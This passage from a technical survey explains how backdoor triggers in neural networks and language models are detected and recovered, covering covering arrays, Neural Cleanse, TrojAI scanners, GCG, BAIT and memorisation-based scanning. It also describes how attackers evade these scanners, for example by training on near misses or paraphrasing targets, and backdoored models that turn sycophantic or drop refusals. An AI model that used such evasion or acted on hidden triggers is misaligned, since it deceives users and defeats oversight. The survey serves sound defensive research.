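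In the best case, each correct token raises the target's probability by a noticeable amount, whatever the other tokens are. The tester can then find the tokens one position at a time, which takes at most k·q queries instead of q^k. For five tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 500,000 queries, or 50 seconds at the speed assumed above, instead of 3.2 × 10^13 years.

Real triggers are rarely so convenient, and other strings can raise the same probabilities. The black-box method in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It then needs a separate verification stage to tell planted triggers from other adversarial strings.

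Probabilities also don't help if they stay the same until the whole trigger is present. For example, the single neuron described earlier can output 1% for every prompt without the complete trigger and 99% for every prompt with it. The tester then learns from each query only whether the prompt contains the complete trigger, and again needs N − 1 queries.

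## Tests that check many candidate triggers at once

A black-box tester who tries one candidate per query needs roughly as many queries as there are candidates. But a universal trigger works whatever the rest of the input contains, so the tester can check many candidates in one query. A 1,000-bit input contains 8.3 × 10^12 sets of five positions, and the values in each set form one candidate trigger. If the hidden behaviour doesn't appear, the tester has ruled out 8.3 × 10^12 five-bit universal triggers with a single query.

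### Covering arrays and universal sets

To rule out every universal trigger of length k, the tester needs a set of inputs in which every k positions take every combination of values at least once. Such a set is called a covering array, and theorists also call it a universal set when the positions are bits. For three bits and k = 2, the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough. Any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, so these four tests cover all 12 candidates.

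Random inputs form a covering array if there are enough of them. Suppose each of n positions takes one of q values at random. A given candidate then appears in a given test with probability 1/q^k, and N tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/q^k)^N. There are C(n,k)q^k candidates, so the expected number that all N tests miss is

C(n,k) · q^k · (1 − 1/q^k)^N.

If the expected number of missed candidates is below 1, some set of N tests misses none, because the number missed is always a whole number. Solving for N gives about q^k · ln(C(n,k)q^k) tests. For 1,000 bits and k = 5, there are 2.6 × 10^14 candidates, and about 1,050 tests can cover them all. A set of 1,200 random inputs has less than a 1% chance of missing even one candidate.

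Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) reduce the number of tests in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* by drawing fewer random tests and then adding one for each candidate that the random tests miss. For the same 1,000 bits, their formula gives about 970 tests.

The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of positions. With a million bits instead of 1,000, the random bound rises from 1,050 tests to about 2,130. Trigger length, k, has a much larger effect. For 1,000 bits, k = 10 takes about 62,000 tests and k = 20 takes about 115 million, which is still only three hours at 10,000 queries a second. No design can avoid this growth. *Uniform Universal Sets, Splitters, and Bisectors* (Burjons and Rossmanith, 2025) cites a lower bound proportional to 2^k log n, and known deterministic constructions come close to it.

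Finding one particular trigger takes fewer tests than ruling out every possible trigger. If the attacker chose a five-bit trigger without knowing the tests, each random test contains it with probability 1/32, however long the input is. The tester then has a 99% chance of including it in at least one of 146 tests.

Once a test sets off the behaviour, the tester can find the responsible bits by group testing, the method laboratories use when they pool blood samples and split up only the pools that test positive. The tester flips a block of bits. If the behaviour persists, none of the trigger's bits are in the block. If it stops, at least one is, and the tester halves the block and tries again. Each trigger bit takes about ten queries to find among 1,000, so a five-bit trigger takes about 50. (This assumes that the flips don't happen to switch on a different trigger.)

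### Why the clique network is still hard

An algorithm that needs about 2^k · k · log n queries is fixed-parameter tractable. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for small changes, because the triggers in those hard networks aren't universal. In the clique network, setting the k bits of a clique to 1 works when all other bits are 0, but setting other bits to 1 usually adds pairs of vertices with no edge between them, which cancels the effect. A random test of 1,000 bits sets about 500 of them to 1. If the graph has half the possible edges, about 62,000 pairs among those 500 vertices have no edge, so the total inside the step function is around −62,000 whether or not the graph contains a clique.

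The tester could use sparser tests, which set fewer bits to 1. Burjons and Rossmanith construct universal sets in which every test sets the same fraction α of the bits to 1, using roughly (1/α)^k · log n tests. This helps if a trigger still works when a few other bits are also 1. For the clique network, however, the tests may have to be so sparse that each sets only k bits to 1, and so checks only one candidate.

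Finding universal triggers is also hard, even with one hidden layer. But in the networks used to prove this, any k+1 of the x bits force the output to 1. Nearly every random test produces the target output, so the tester can't tell whether k bits would have been enough. Batch testing needs a model that rarely shows the behaviour without a trigger, such as one with a stealthy backdoor. However, if no test in a covering array produces the target output, the model has no universal trigger of up to k positions, whatever its architecture.

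### Three kinds of text trigger

The factor q^k is only 2^k for bits, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it reaches 10^15 at k = 3. With a vocabulary that large, the work a scan takes depends on how strictly the trigger fixes the positions of its tokens.

Suppose first that the trigger needs three particular tokens at three fixed positions, counted from the start of the prompt. Each test contains only one of the 10^15 possible combinations at those positions, so any covering array needs at least 10^15 tests. For 1,000-token prompts, the random bound is 5.3 × 10^16 tests, far below the 1.7 × 10^23 candidates. But even 10^15 tests would take 3,200 years, as calculated earlier.

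The search takes far fewer prompts if the trigger works with its three tokens anywhere in the prompt, in any order. There are 1.7 × 10^14 sets of three tokens, and a prompt of 1,000 different tokens contains 1.7 × 10^8 of them, so a full scan needs at least about a million prompts. A simple method needs 4.5 million. The tester divides the vocabulary into 301 groups of at most 333 tokens and writes one prompt for each combination of three groups, containing all their tokens. Any three tokens belong to at most three groups, so at least one prompt contains them all.

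If the order matters but the tokens can be far apart, the tester can shuffle each prompt. A random shuffle puts three given tokens in the right order one time in six, and about 114 shuffles are enough to put every set of three tokens in a prompt in every order. The total is then about 5 × 10^8 prompts.

Many planted triggers are phrases, whose tokens must be next to each other. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, studies models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words. A context of a million tokens contains nearly 1.7 × 10^17 unordered sets of three positions, but only about a million three-token phrases. Covering all 10^15 phrases therefore takes at least 10^9 such contexts. The tester can reach this minimum by cutting up a de Bruijn sequence, a string in which every phrase of a given length appears exactly once, with neighbouring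 pieces overlapping by two tokens.

| What the trigger requires (k = 3) | Candidates | Fewest tests | Tokens per test | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens at exact positions | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| tokens anywhere, in any order | 1.7 × 10^14 | 10^6 | 1,000 | 10^9 |
| a phrase | 10^15 | 10^9 | 1,000,000 | 10^15 |

For phrases, long contexts reduce the number of queries but hardly reduce the computation. Testing each three-token phrase in its own prompt would take 3 × 10^15 tokens, only three times as many as testing them in long contexts. Each additional token in the phrase multiplies the work by 100,000, so a nine-token phrase, the length of Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger, would need about 10^39 contexts.

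### Software faults and hardware trojans

Software engineers use covering arrays to find settings that cause a failure only in combination. The method depends on what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the interaction rule: most failures involve one or two settings, and progressively fewer involve three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value caused about 40% of the failures, and three or fewer parameters caused almost 90%. No fault in the data involved seven parameters. NIST reports that in multiple studies, covering all combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*, this took 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

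The rule describes accidental faults, but an attacker can deliberately choose a longer trigger, so covering all combinations of six settings doesn't guarantee finding a trigger that needs seven. Tests can also miss a fault even when they include the right combination. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, warns in a tutorial about timing problems and values that don't propagate through the program.

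Hardware trojans are a closer match for backdoored models. A hardware trojan is a small malicious circuit, hidden in a chip, that acts when certain input bits take certain values. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tested an encryption module for AES, a standard cipher, with 128 input bits to search. One of their trojans switched the module between encrypting and decrypting when eight bits of the key matched a particular pattern. They compared the module's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the cipher.

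| Trigger length covered | Tests | Bit patterns covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 32,512 |
| 4 | 112 | 1.7 × 10^8 |
| 6 | 720 | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| 8 | 17,544 | 3.7 × 10^14 |

Every set of tests that covered a trojan's trigger length activated the trojan. The 17,544 tests activated each of the eight-bit trojans between 43 and 272 times. The 720 tests also activated all of them, although they were guaranteed to cover triggers of only up to six bits. This is expected, since 720 random inputs contain a given eight-bit pattern 2.8 times on average.

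Voyiatzis and colleagues recommend covering arrays over random tests because random tests leave gaps. They found that 720 random inputs missed 4.3 million of the six-bit patterns, close to the 4.1 million that the formula above predicts. They couldn't count the gaps for eight bits, but the formula suggests that there would be none, since about 8,600 random tests, half as many as their covering array uses, should cover every eight-bit pattern.

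Later work also located the triggers. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method that, under specific assumptions, identifies the bits and values of any trigger of up to eight bits from the test results alone. For longer triggers, Simos, Kampel and Kitsos (2022), in *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses*, recommend established hardware tests. Longer triggers need more extra circuitry, which makes them easier for these tests to detect. This advantage doesn't carry over to neural networks, where a single neuron can check for a long trigger as easily as for a short one.

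### Covering sets of pixels

Covering arrays fail when a change works on only one image. A related tool, the covering design, can still help if the tester can see the weights. A covering design is a collection of sets of more than k positions, called blocks, such that any k positions lie together in at least one block. It covers only positions, so the tester needs another way to handle the values.

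*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses such designs to prove that no change of up to k pixels alters a network's decision on a given image. If no change to a block of 34 pixels alters the decision, then no change to any four of those pixels does either. One proof for the block therefore replaces C(34,4) = 46,376 proofs for sets of four. Each proof uses bounds like those in Pham and Sun's verifier to cover all values of the block's pixels at once.

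Larger blocks mean fewer proofs, but the bounds get looser and more of the proofs fail. In one run with k = 4 on a 784-pixel image of a digit, the verifier succeeded on 94% of sampled blocks of 34 pixels but only 66% of blocks of 41. The program CoVerD predicted that verifying 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels would be faster than verifying 137,561 averaging 41, because fewer would need splitting into smaller blocks. Including the splits, it made 659,326 verifier calls in 23 minutes on eight graphics processors. Checking each of the 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels separately would take about 24,000 times as many calls.

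In the worst case, the program has to split blocks down to sets of k pixels, so this doesn't contradict the hardness results either.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) bounds the network's output with a linear function instead of requiring one block to contain all the changed pixels. The worst k-pixel change to a linear function is easy to find by adding up the k largest contributions, as with a perceptron. If the bound is too loose to prove the decision safe, the program fixes one changed pixel and bounds the effect of the others, or uses a covering design to narrow down where some of the changes are.

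With a limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases (87%) at five pixels, compared with 100 for CoVerD and 375 for an improved version of it. At six pixels, FocusBranch verified 57%. The networks in these tests had at most 4,504 neurons. On a network with 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch at only three pixels, and it verified eight of nine images in an average of 13 minutes each.

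### Combinations in prompts

Recent work applies covering arrays to language models, but to features of a prompt rather than to its tokens. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when its four options are reordered. There are 23 ways to reorder them, but six orders are enough to show any three options in every relative order. On four school and university subjects, testing those six revealed between 78% and 100% of the questions where testing all 23 revealed a changed answer. In business ethics, it revealed 63 of 70.

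The model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, so covering each combination once may not be enough. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies arrays that cover every combination several times. If a trigger works half the time, independently from test to test, the chance that seven tests containing it all miss it is less than 1%.

*ASTRAL* (2025) describes unsafe test prompts by features such as topic and writing style, and suggests using covering arrays to choose among the combinations. What a clean result rules out depends on how the tester divides prompts into features, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose the image and the question can each be altered in 20 ways, made up of four types of alteration at five strengths. Covering every pair of image and question alterations takes 400 tests. If type and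 strength count as separate features, 25 tests cover every pair of feature values, but they leave out most of the 400 pairs of alterations. Similarly, tests that cover every pair of topic and style may never contain a planted phrase.

None of these studies looked for planted triggers. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the approach assumes most failures come from interactions between a few factors, an assumption that an attacker can deliberately violate.

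### When the trigger is present but nothing happens

A covering array guarantees that a short trigger appears in some test. It doesn't guarantee that the model responds, or that the tester notices.

Many triggers depend on the rest of the prompt. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:", for example, does nothing unless the prompt also contains a question and a user's wrong answer. A million-token string of random phrases could contain "Quartz ledger:" without revealing the backdoor. In an input made of bits, each additional bit that must have a particular value effectively makes the trigger one bit longer. If a five-bit trigger also needs 15 other bits to have particular values, a random input sets it off about once in a million tries instead of once in 32.

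The filler may also suppress the behaviour. Suppose the trigger consists of three tokens anywhere in the prompt, and each other token has an independent 1% chance of stopping it from working. In a 1,000-token prompt, the trigger works only about once in 22,000 times. Shorter prompts contain fewer candidates but are less likely to suppress the trigger. The best length is about the number of trigger tokens divided by each filler token's chance of suppression, or 300 tokens here. Covering every set of three tokens once takes at least 37 million prompts of that length. The trigger works in only 5% of the prompts that contain it, so the tester needs about 20 times as many prompts to expect one response.

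Long contexts can dilute a trigger even if no single token suppresses it. A million-token context has room for the whole vocabulary ten times over, so one prompt could contain every trigger that works with its tokens anywhere and in any order. A clean result from that prompt would be weak evidence, since an attacker who trained the backdoor on short prompts had no reason to make it work in long ones. In the simplified transformer described earlier, each token's contribution is inversely proportional to the length of the prompt. Real attention layers can concentrate on a few tokens, so the loss may be smaller. Testers could measure it by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model and lengthening the prompt until the trigger stops working.

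A backdoor is easier to find when inputs other than the exact trigger also set it off. In the image-generator add-ons that *TokenScanner* examined, most fragments of a trigger did so, as did many tokens with similar internal representations. If any of ten tokens worked in each position of a three-token trigger, a random three-token phrase would be 1,000 times as likely to set off the backdoor as it would be if only the exact trigger worked.

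Finally, the tester has to recognise the behaviour. Voyiatzis and colleagues had a trusted copy of the cipher, so any difference in the output revealed the trojan. Someone testing a suspect model usually has no trusted copy to compare it with, and even a clean model may respond strangely to a prompt full of unrelated tokens. The tester would notice a switch from English to French but might miss a subtle error in computer code.

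For a classifier, the tester can instead check whether any input bit is correlated with a label. Suppose a clean model gives the target label to 10% of random inputs, and a five-bit trigger always produces that label. Inputs with a given trigger bit set correctly then get the label 15.6% of the time, compared with 10% for inputs with that bit set incorrectly. After 5,000 random tests, this difference is about six standard errors, which is enough to pick out the trigger's bits from 1,000 input bits. The same comparison is much harder for a language model if the tester doesn't know which behaviour to count.

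## Searching with gradients and output probabilities

A tester who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how much raising each input value slightly would change the target class's score. For a 784-pixel image, a black-box tester needs 785 queries to measure this, because they have to change one pixel at a time. Computing the gradient gives all 784 values with about as much computation as three runs of the model.

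Trigger inversion uses this information to reconstruct a working trigger without enumerating candidates. The tester starts from an arbitrary patch or phrase, changes it slightly in the direction that raises the target's score, and repeats. The computation per step doesn't grow as q^k, but the search isn't guaranteed to find a trigger. A gradient only shows how small changes to the current candidate would affect the score, so the method works best when partly correct triggers score better than wrong ones.

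### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a scanner for image classifiers that treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Getting a classifier to label images of every other class as class A normally takes a large change to the images, but a change the size of the trigger is enough if A is the attacker's target.

For each class, the scanner looks for the smallest patch that sends all images to that class. It has two unknowns, a pattern Δ that gives each pixel a colour and a mask m that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The stamped image is

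x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and values in between blend the two. Blending lets the optimiser follow a gradient for the mask as well as for the colours. The optimiser then minimises

loss(target class, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images, where f is the classifier and |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. Without the penalty on |m|, the optimiser could simply paint over the whole image. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

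The last step is an outlier test on the patch sizes. Suppose the patches for a ten-class model have sizes 15, 55, 60, 65, 70, 74, 78, 82, 88 and 95. The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 11. Multiplying 11 by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives a typical spread of 16.3. The smallest patch is 57 below the median, so its anomaly index is 57/16.3, or 3.5. The scanner flags any class whose patch size is below the median and whose index is above 2.

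A ten-class model therefore takes ten optimisations, however many possible patches there are.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the clean versions. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the scanner also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. A full scan of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

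The test relies on the trigger being small, working on images of every class, and targeting only a few classes. In the traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes and 32 × 32 images, the scanner missed white squares larger than 14 × 14. It also performed worse when more than eight classes each had their own trigger. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the tester has to run an optimisation for each pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 instead of 43.

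### What later image scanners changed

Many later scanners came out of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several that relax the assumptions of Neural Cleanse or need less computation.

K-Arm speeds up the scanning of models with many classes. It optimises a patch for one class for a few steps, then chooses the next class based on how small its patch is and how fast that patch is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so classes whose patches shrink slowly at first can still be chosen again. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with scanners that process every class in full.

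Ex-Ray deals with false alarms on clean classifiers, where a small patch may turn one class into another because the two classes differ in only a few features. Ex-Ray finds the neurons that distinguish the two classes on clean images and treats the patch as natural if it acts on the same neurons. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

Some triggers, such as a colour filter over the whole photograph, aren't patches. UNICORN handles these by optimising a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern, so the mask can select, for example, frequencies instead of pixels. The triggers it reconstructed worked on an average of 95.6% of images.

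Scanning an object detector takes many more searches because the model labels many boxes in each image. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed only ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by discarding unlikely class pairs and boxes early.

### Why text is harder

Tokens are discrete, so a gradient search can't adjust them in small steps as it can adjust the brightness of a pixel. One solution is to let each trigger position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and optimise the weights. The result may be a mixture that no prompt can contain, as with the false triggers described earlier. DBS, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, therefore forces each mixture towards a single token. It does so gradually, because forcing it from the start makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck on tokens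 that don't work. PICCOLO, from the same programme, takes the words to which the optimiser gives the most weight and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to their presence, rather than trying to reconstruct the exact trigger.

Another method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), always works with real tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position and shortlists the most promising ones. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and repeats the process.

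All these methods work only if the loss changes before the trigger is complete. The table shows the probability of the attacker's target when some of the trigger tokens are correct, for three models with a three-token trigger in a known position.

| Correct tokens | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

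With a vocabulary of 100,000, a tester who sees only probabilities can find model A's trigger one token at a time, in at most 300,000 queries. In model B, the tester has to find two tokens together, which takes up to 10^10 queries, and then the third, which takes up to 100,000 more. Model C takes up to 10^15 queries. At 10,000 queries a second, these searches would take at most about 30 seconds, 12 days and 3,200 years, respectively.

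Gradients speed up the search of model A further, because one gradient can rank all 300,000 replacements. They may not help with model C. Suppose model C detects the trigger with a neuron that computes relu(s − 2.5), where s is the number of correct tokens. If s is 0, 1 or 2, the neuron's output and gradient are both 0, so the gradient can't rank the replacements.

Attackers can make a model more like model C by adding training examples in which near misses don't set off the backdoor, as GRASP and BELT+ do. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that changing only the training settings can have the same effect. They planted backdoors in text classifiers using ordinary settings, longer and more aggressive training, or gentler training that stopped as soon as the backdoor worked.

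In one closely examined model, aggressive training removed most of the gradient information in a wide area around the trigger. Gentle training left a usable gradient, but the loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 under ordinary training. A scanner could therefore reach the trigger without identifying it. Making training more aggressive or gentler than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. PICCOLO and DBS had detected 81% and 69% of the backdoored models in a TrojAI benchmark, but that benchmark used ordinary training settings.

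With language models that write text, the tester may also not know which output to optimise for, whereas a classifier has a short list of labels to try. A seven-token target has up to 32,000^7, or 3.4 × 10^31, possibilities with Llama-2's vocabulary, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT*. They tried optimising the trigger and the target together, rewarding triggers that made the model give the same answer to different prompts. In one Llama-2 model, four optimisers ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, whereas the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

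### Searching for the target instead

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for the trigger.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click", followed by a malicious link, whenever a prompt contains the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. In the poisoned training examples, the model needs the trigger to predict "Click", but it can predict the rest from the answer's earlier tokens. Because few ordinary answers start this way, training does little to make those later predictions depend on the trigger. If a tester puts "Click" at the start of the answer to a harmless question, the model is likely to complete the attacker's sentence.

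The share of training answers starting with the target's first token that come from poisoned examples depends on how rarely ordinary answers start with that token. Suppose 1% of training examples are poisoned and one in 10,000 ordinary answers starts with the token. Then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or 99%, of the answers that start with it come from poisoned examples. If 1% of ordinary answers start with it, the share is only about half.

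Shen and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound. Let m be the length of the target, ε the share of poisoned examples and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability of the correct answer on ordinary examples. Once the first t − 1 target tokens are in place, the average probability of the next one is at least approximately

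ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1) ].

The second term in the denominator is usually negligible because it is divided by the vocabulary size. The ε's then cancel, leaving about α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth, even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned.

The derivation assumes that the target never appears in ordinary examples and that the model spreads its errors evenly over the vocabulary. It also averages over prompts with and without the trigger, but a scanner has only prompts without it. A model could in principle check for the trigger before writing every token, in which case the bound would provide no information about the scan. BAIT depends on ordinary training not producing such models.

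The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and put the same token from the vocabulary at the start of each answer.
2. Run the model and average its probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probability is spread over many tokens, abandon this starting token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the five leading tokens and add the one with the most confident continuation.
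4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, and record the average probability of the tokens added.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest average is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 corrects errors that come from using only 20 prompts. One model's target started with "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A scanner that always took the leading token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with an average probability of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT looked one step ahead and found that "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, so "have" would have led even without the look-ahead.

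BAIT needs roughly one pass over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, testing every starting token takes 640,000 runs. Even if BAIT followed all of them to 20 tokens, it would need about 12 million runs, not counting the look-ahead. Enumerating three-token triggers would take 3.3 × 10^13. The number of runs BAIT needs doesn't depend on the trigger's length, but it does depend on the size of the vocabulary. In one set of tests, scans averaged 290 seconds for Llama-2 (32,000 tokens), 1,013 for Llama-3 (128,000) and 2,395 for Gemma (256,000).

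### BAIT's results and failures

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, about half of them backdoored. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner has an ROC-AUC of 1. On 122 open models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five optimisers that searched for the trigger and target together averaged 0.61. BAIT missed one of ten backdoored Gemma models and raised a false alarm on one of five clean Mistral models. It classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters.

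BAIT needs output probabilities but not weights, so it can scan some proprietary models. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. The interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but BAIT still gave all three models scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the targets exactly and five of the seven tokens in the third.

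An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between target tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered in this way, BAIT's score was still 0.93. At 20% each, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The evasion also lowered the model's quality score by a third and made it produce the target without the trigger on 9% of prompts.

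Paraphrasing the target was an easier way to evade BAIT. When the attacker used 10 or 20 versions of the same message and poisoned 10% of the data, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models. The backdoor worked only about half the time, but an attacker with many chances might accept that. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models.

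More fundamentally, BAIT can only find a backdoor if the attacker's target is a particular piece of text. When triggered, Khilar's backdoored model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests, and Gaperon-8B switches to French, so neither has a fixed sentence for BAIT to find. A high score also doesn't always mean there is a backdoor, since a clean model may complete a passage it memorised from its training data.

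### Detection in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested scanners on models that the contestants hadn't seen. The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | sentiment of a text | 0.95 |
| September 2022 | image classification | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | object detection | 0.93 |
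| February 2024 | network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | language models | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. However, these results include a perfect score on language models by BAIT, which doesn't reconstruct triggers.

Four teams had a perfect score in the language-model round, but only on models whose planted triggers each worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best scanners on 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst scanner performed close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made much less difference, with a median drop of under 0.05.

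The triggers and targets for the language models in that round were all fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They also found that scanners often adapted to the details of one round and did worse elsewhere.

### Recovering the planted trigger

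A scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger, as Neural Cleanse sometimes did. In one face-recognition model, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, but the patch Neural Cleanse reconstructed had a mask size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image. This mismatch matters more for some repairs than others. Retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed patch reduced the planted trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%, while disabling the neurons that responded most to the patch reduced it only to 87.3%.

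For language models, the difference between detection and recovery is larger. Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, described earlier, knew the target strings, so they didn't face the problem BAIT was built to solve. They still found strings unlike the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that a standard version of GCG scored only 0.068 for producing the targets. The winning team's version raised that score almost to 1 but raised the score for resemblance to the planted triggers by only 0.058, so almost all of the improvement came from finding other strings.

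Better optimisation wouldn't have fixed this. Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers were often not local optima. Small changes to them produced strings that worked better, so an optimiser that started from a planted trigger would move away from it. The organisers only partly corrected this in the models for the final phase. One team also found triggers much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, which suggests that the planted backdoors share some internal structure.

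Output probabilities don't reliably separate planted triggers from other strings either. Bhasin and colleagues found that some planted sequences affected the probabilities less than harmless ones did. Scores that multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed-length string also penalised short triggers, because ordinary text filled more of the string.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested how well triggers can be recovered by someone who has the model's weights and knows what the backdoor does. They planted triggers in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it write in a negative tone.

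One search for single-token triggers covered 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely ones. In several models, the planted token worked more than 90% of the time, but many other tokens also had high success rates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted token ranked near the middle. The training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so a successful token wasn't necessarily the attacker's.

GCG also found strings that made the models comply but recovered none of the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues then added a reward for changing the internal direction associated with refusal, which produced more effective jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers. A third method used second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, to measure how much each token altered the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It recovered 42% of the triggers when combined with a measure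 of refusal.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something is odd about these models but hard to recover the triggers. They also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, since ordinary models contain countless harmless instructions that act like triggers. BAIT is a partial counterexample because it doesn't require knowing the attacker's purpose, but it relies on the backdoor having a fixed target text. Backdoors that remove refusals or change the tone have no such text.

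Even for images, an investigator may learn little from a reconstructed trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest in which 100 people saw reconstructed triggers and tried to pick the correct description of the original from eight options. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised wood grain or elephant skin applied as a texture to the whole image.

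Triggers are easier to recover when the defender has the poisoned training data. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter language model examples from such data and prompted it to generate triggers for a small text classifier. They used the classifier's loss on each candidate as feedback for the next. In one case, the language model picked out the odd string "cf" from the examples and added it to a film review, which flipped the classifier's decision. The whole exchange took 3,607 tokens.

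Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on texts with the proposed triggers and the correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of backdoor, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%, compared with 28% for the next-best defence. One in five training examples was poisoned, which gave the language model many copies of the trigger to learn from, but someone who downloads only the finished model has no such examples.

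## Finding triggers from what training leaves in the model

People who download a model rarely get its training data, but the model may have memorised some of it. If an attacker trained the backdoor on examples that contain the trigger, the model may be able to reproduce one, and the tester can search that text instead of every possible string. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner on this idea. It doesn't require the tester to know the trigger, and it works in four steps.

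### Getting the model to recite the trigger

In a chat model, a fixed marker comes just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including this marker and lets it continue, so the model writes the user's message itself. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after the marker. A model that has memorised those examples will often write the trigger, a question and the attacker's answer.

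The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, varying how randomly the model picks each token. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

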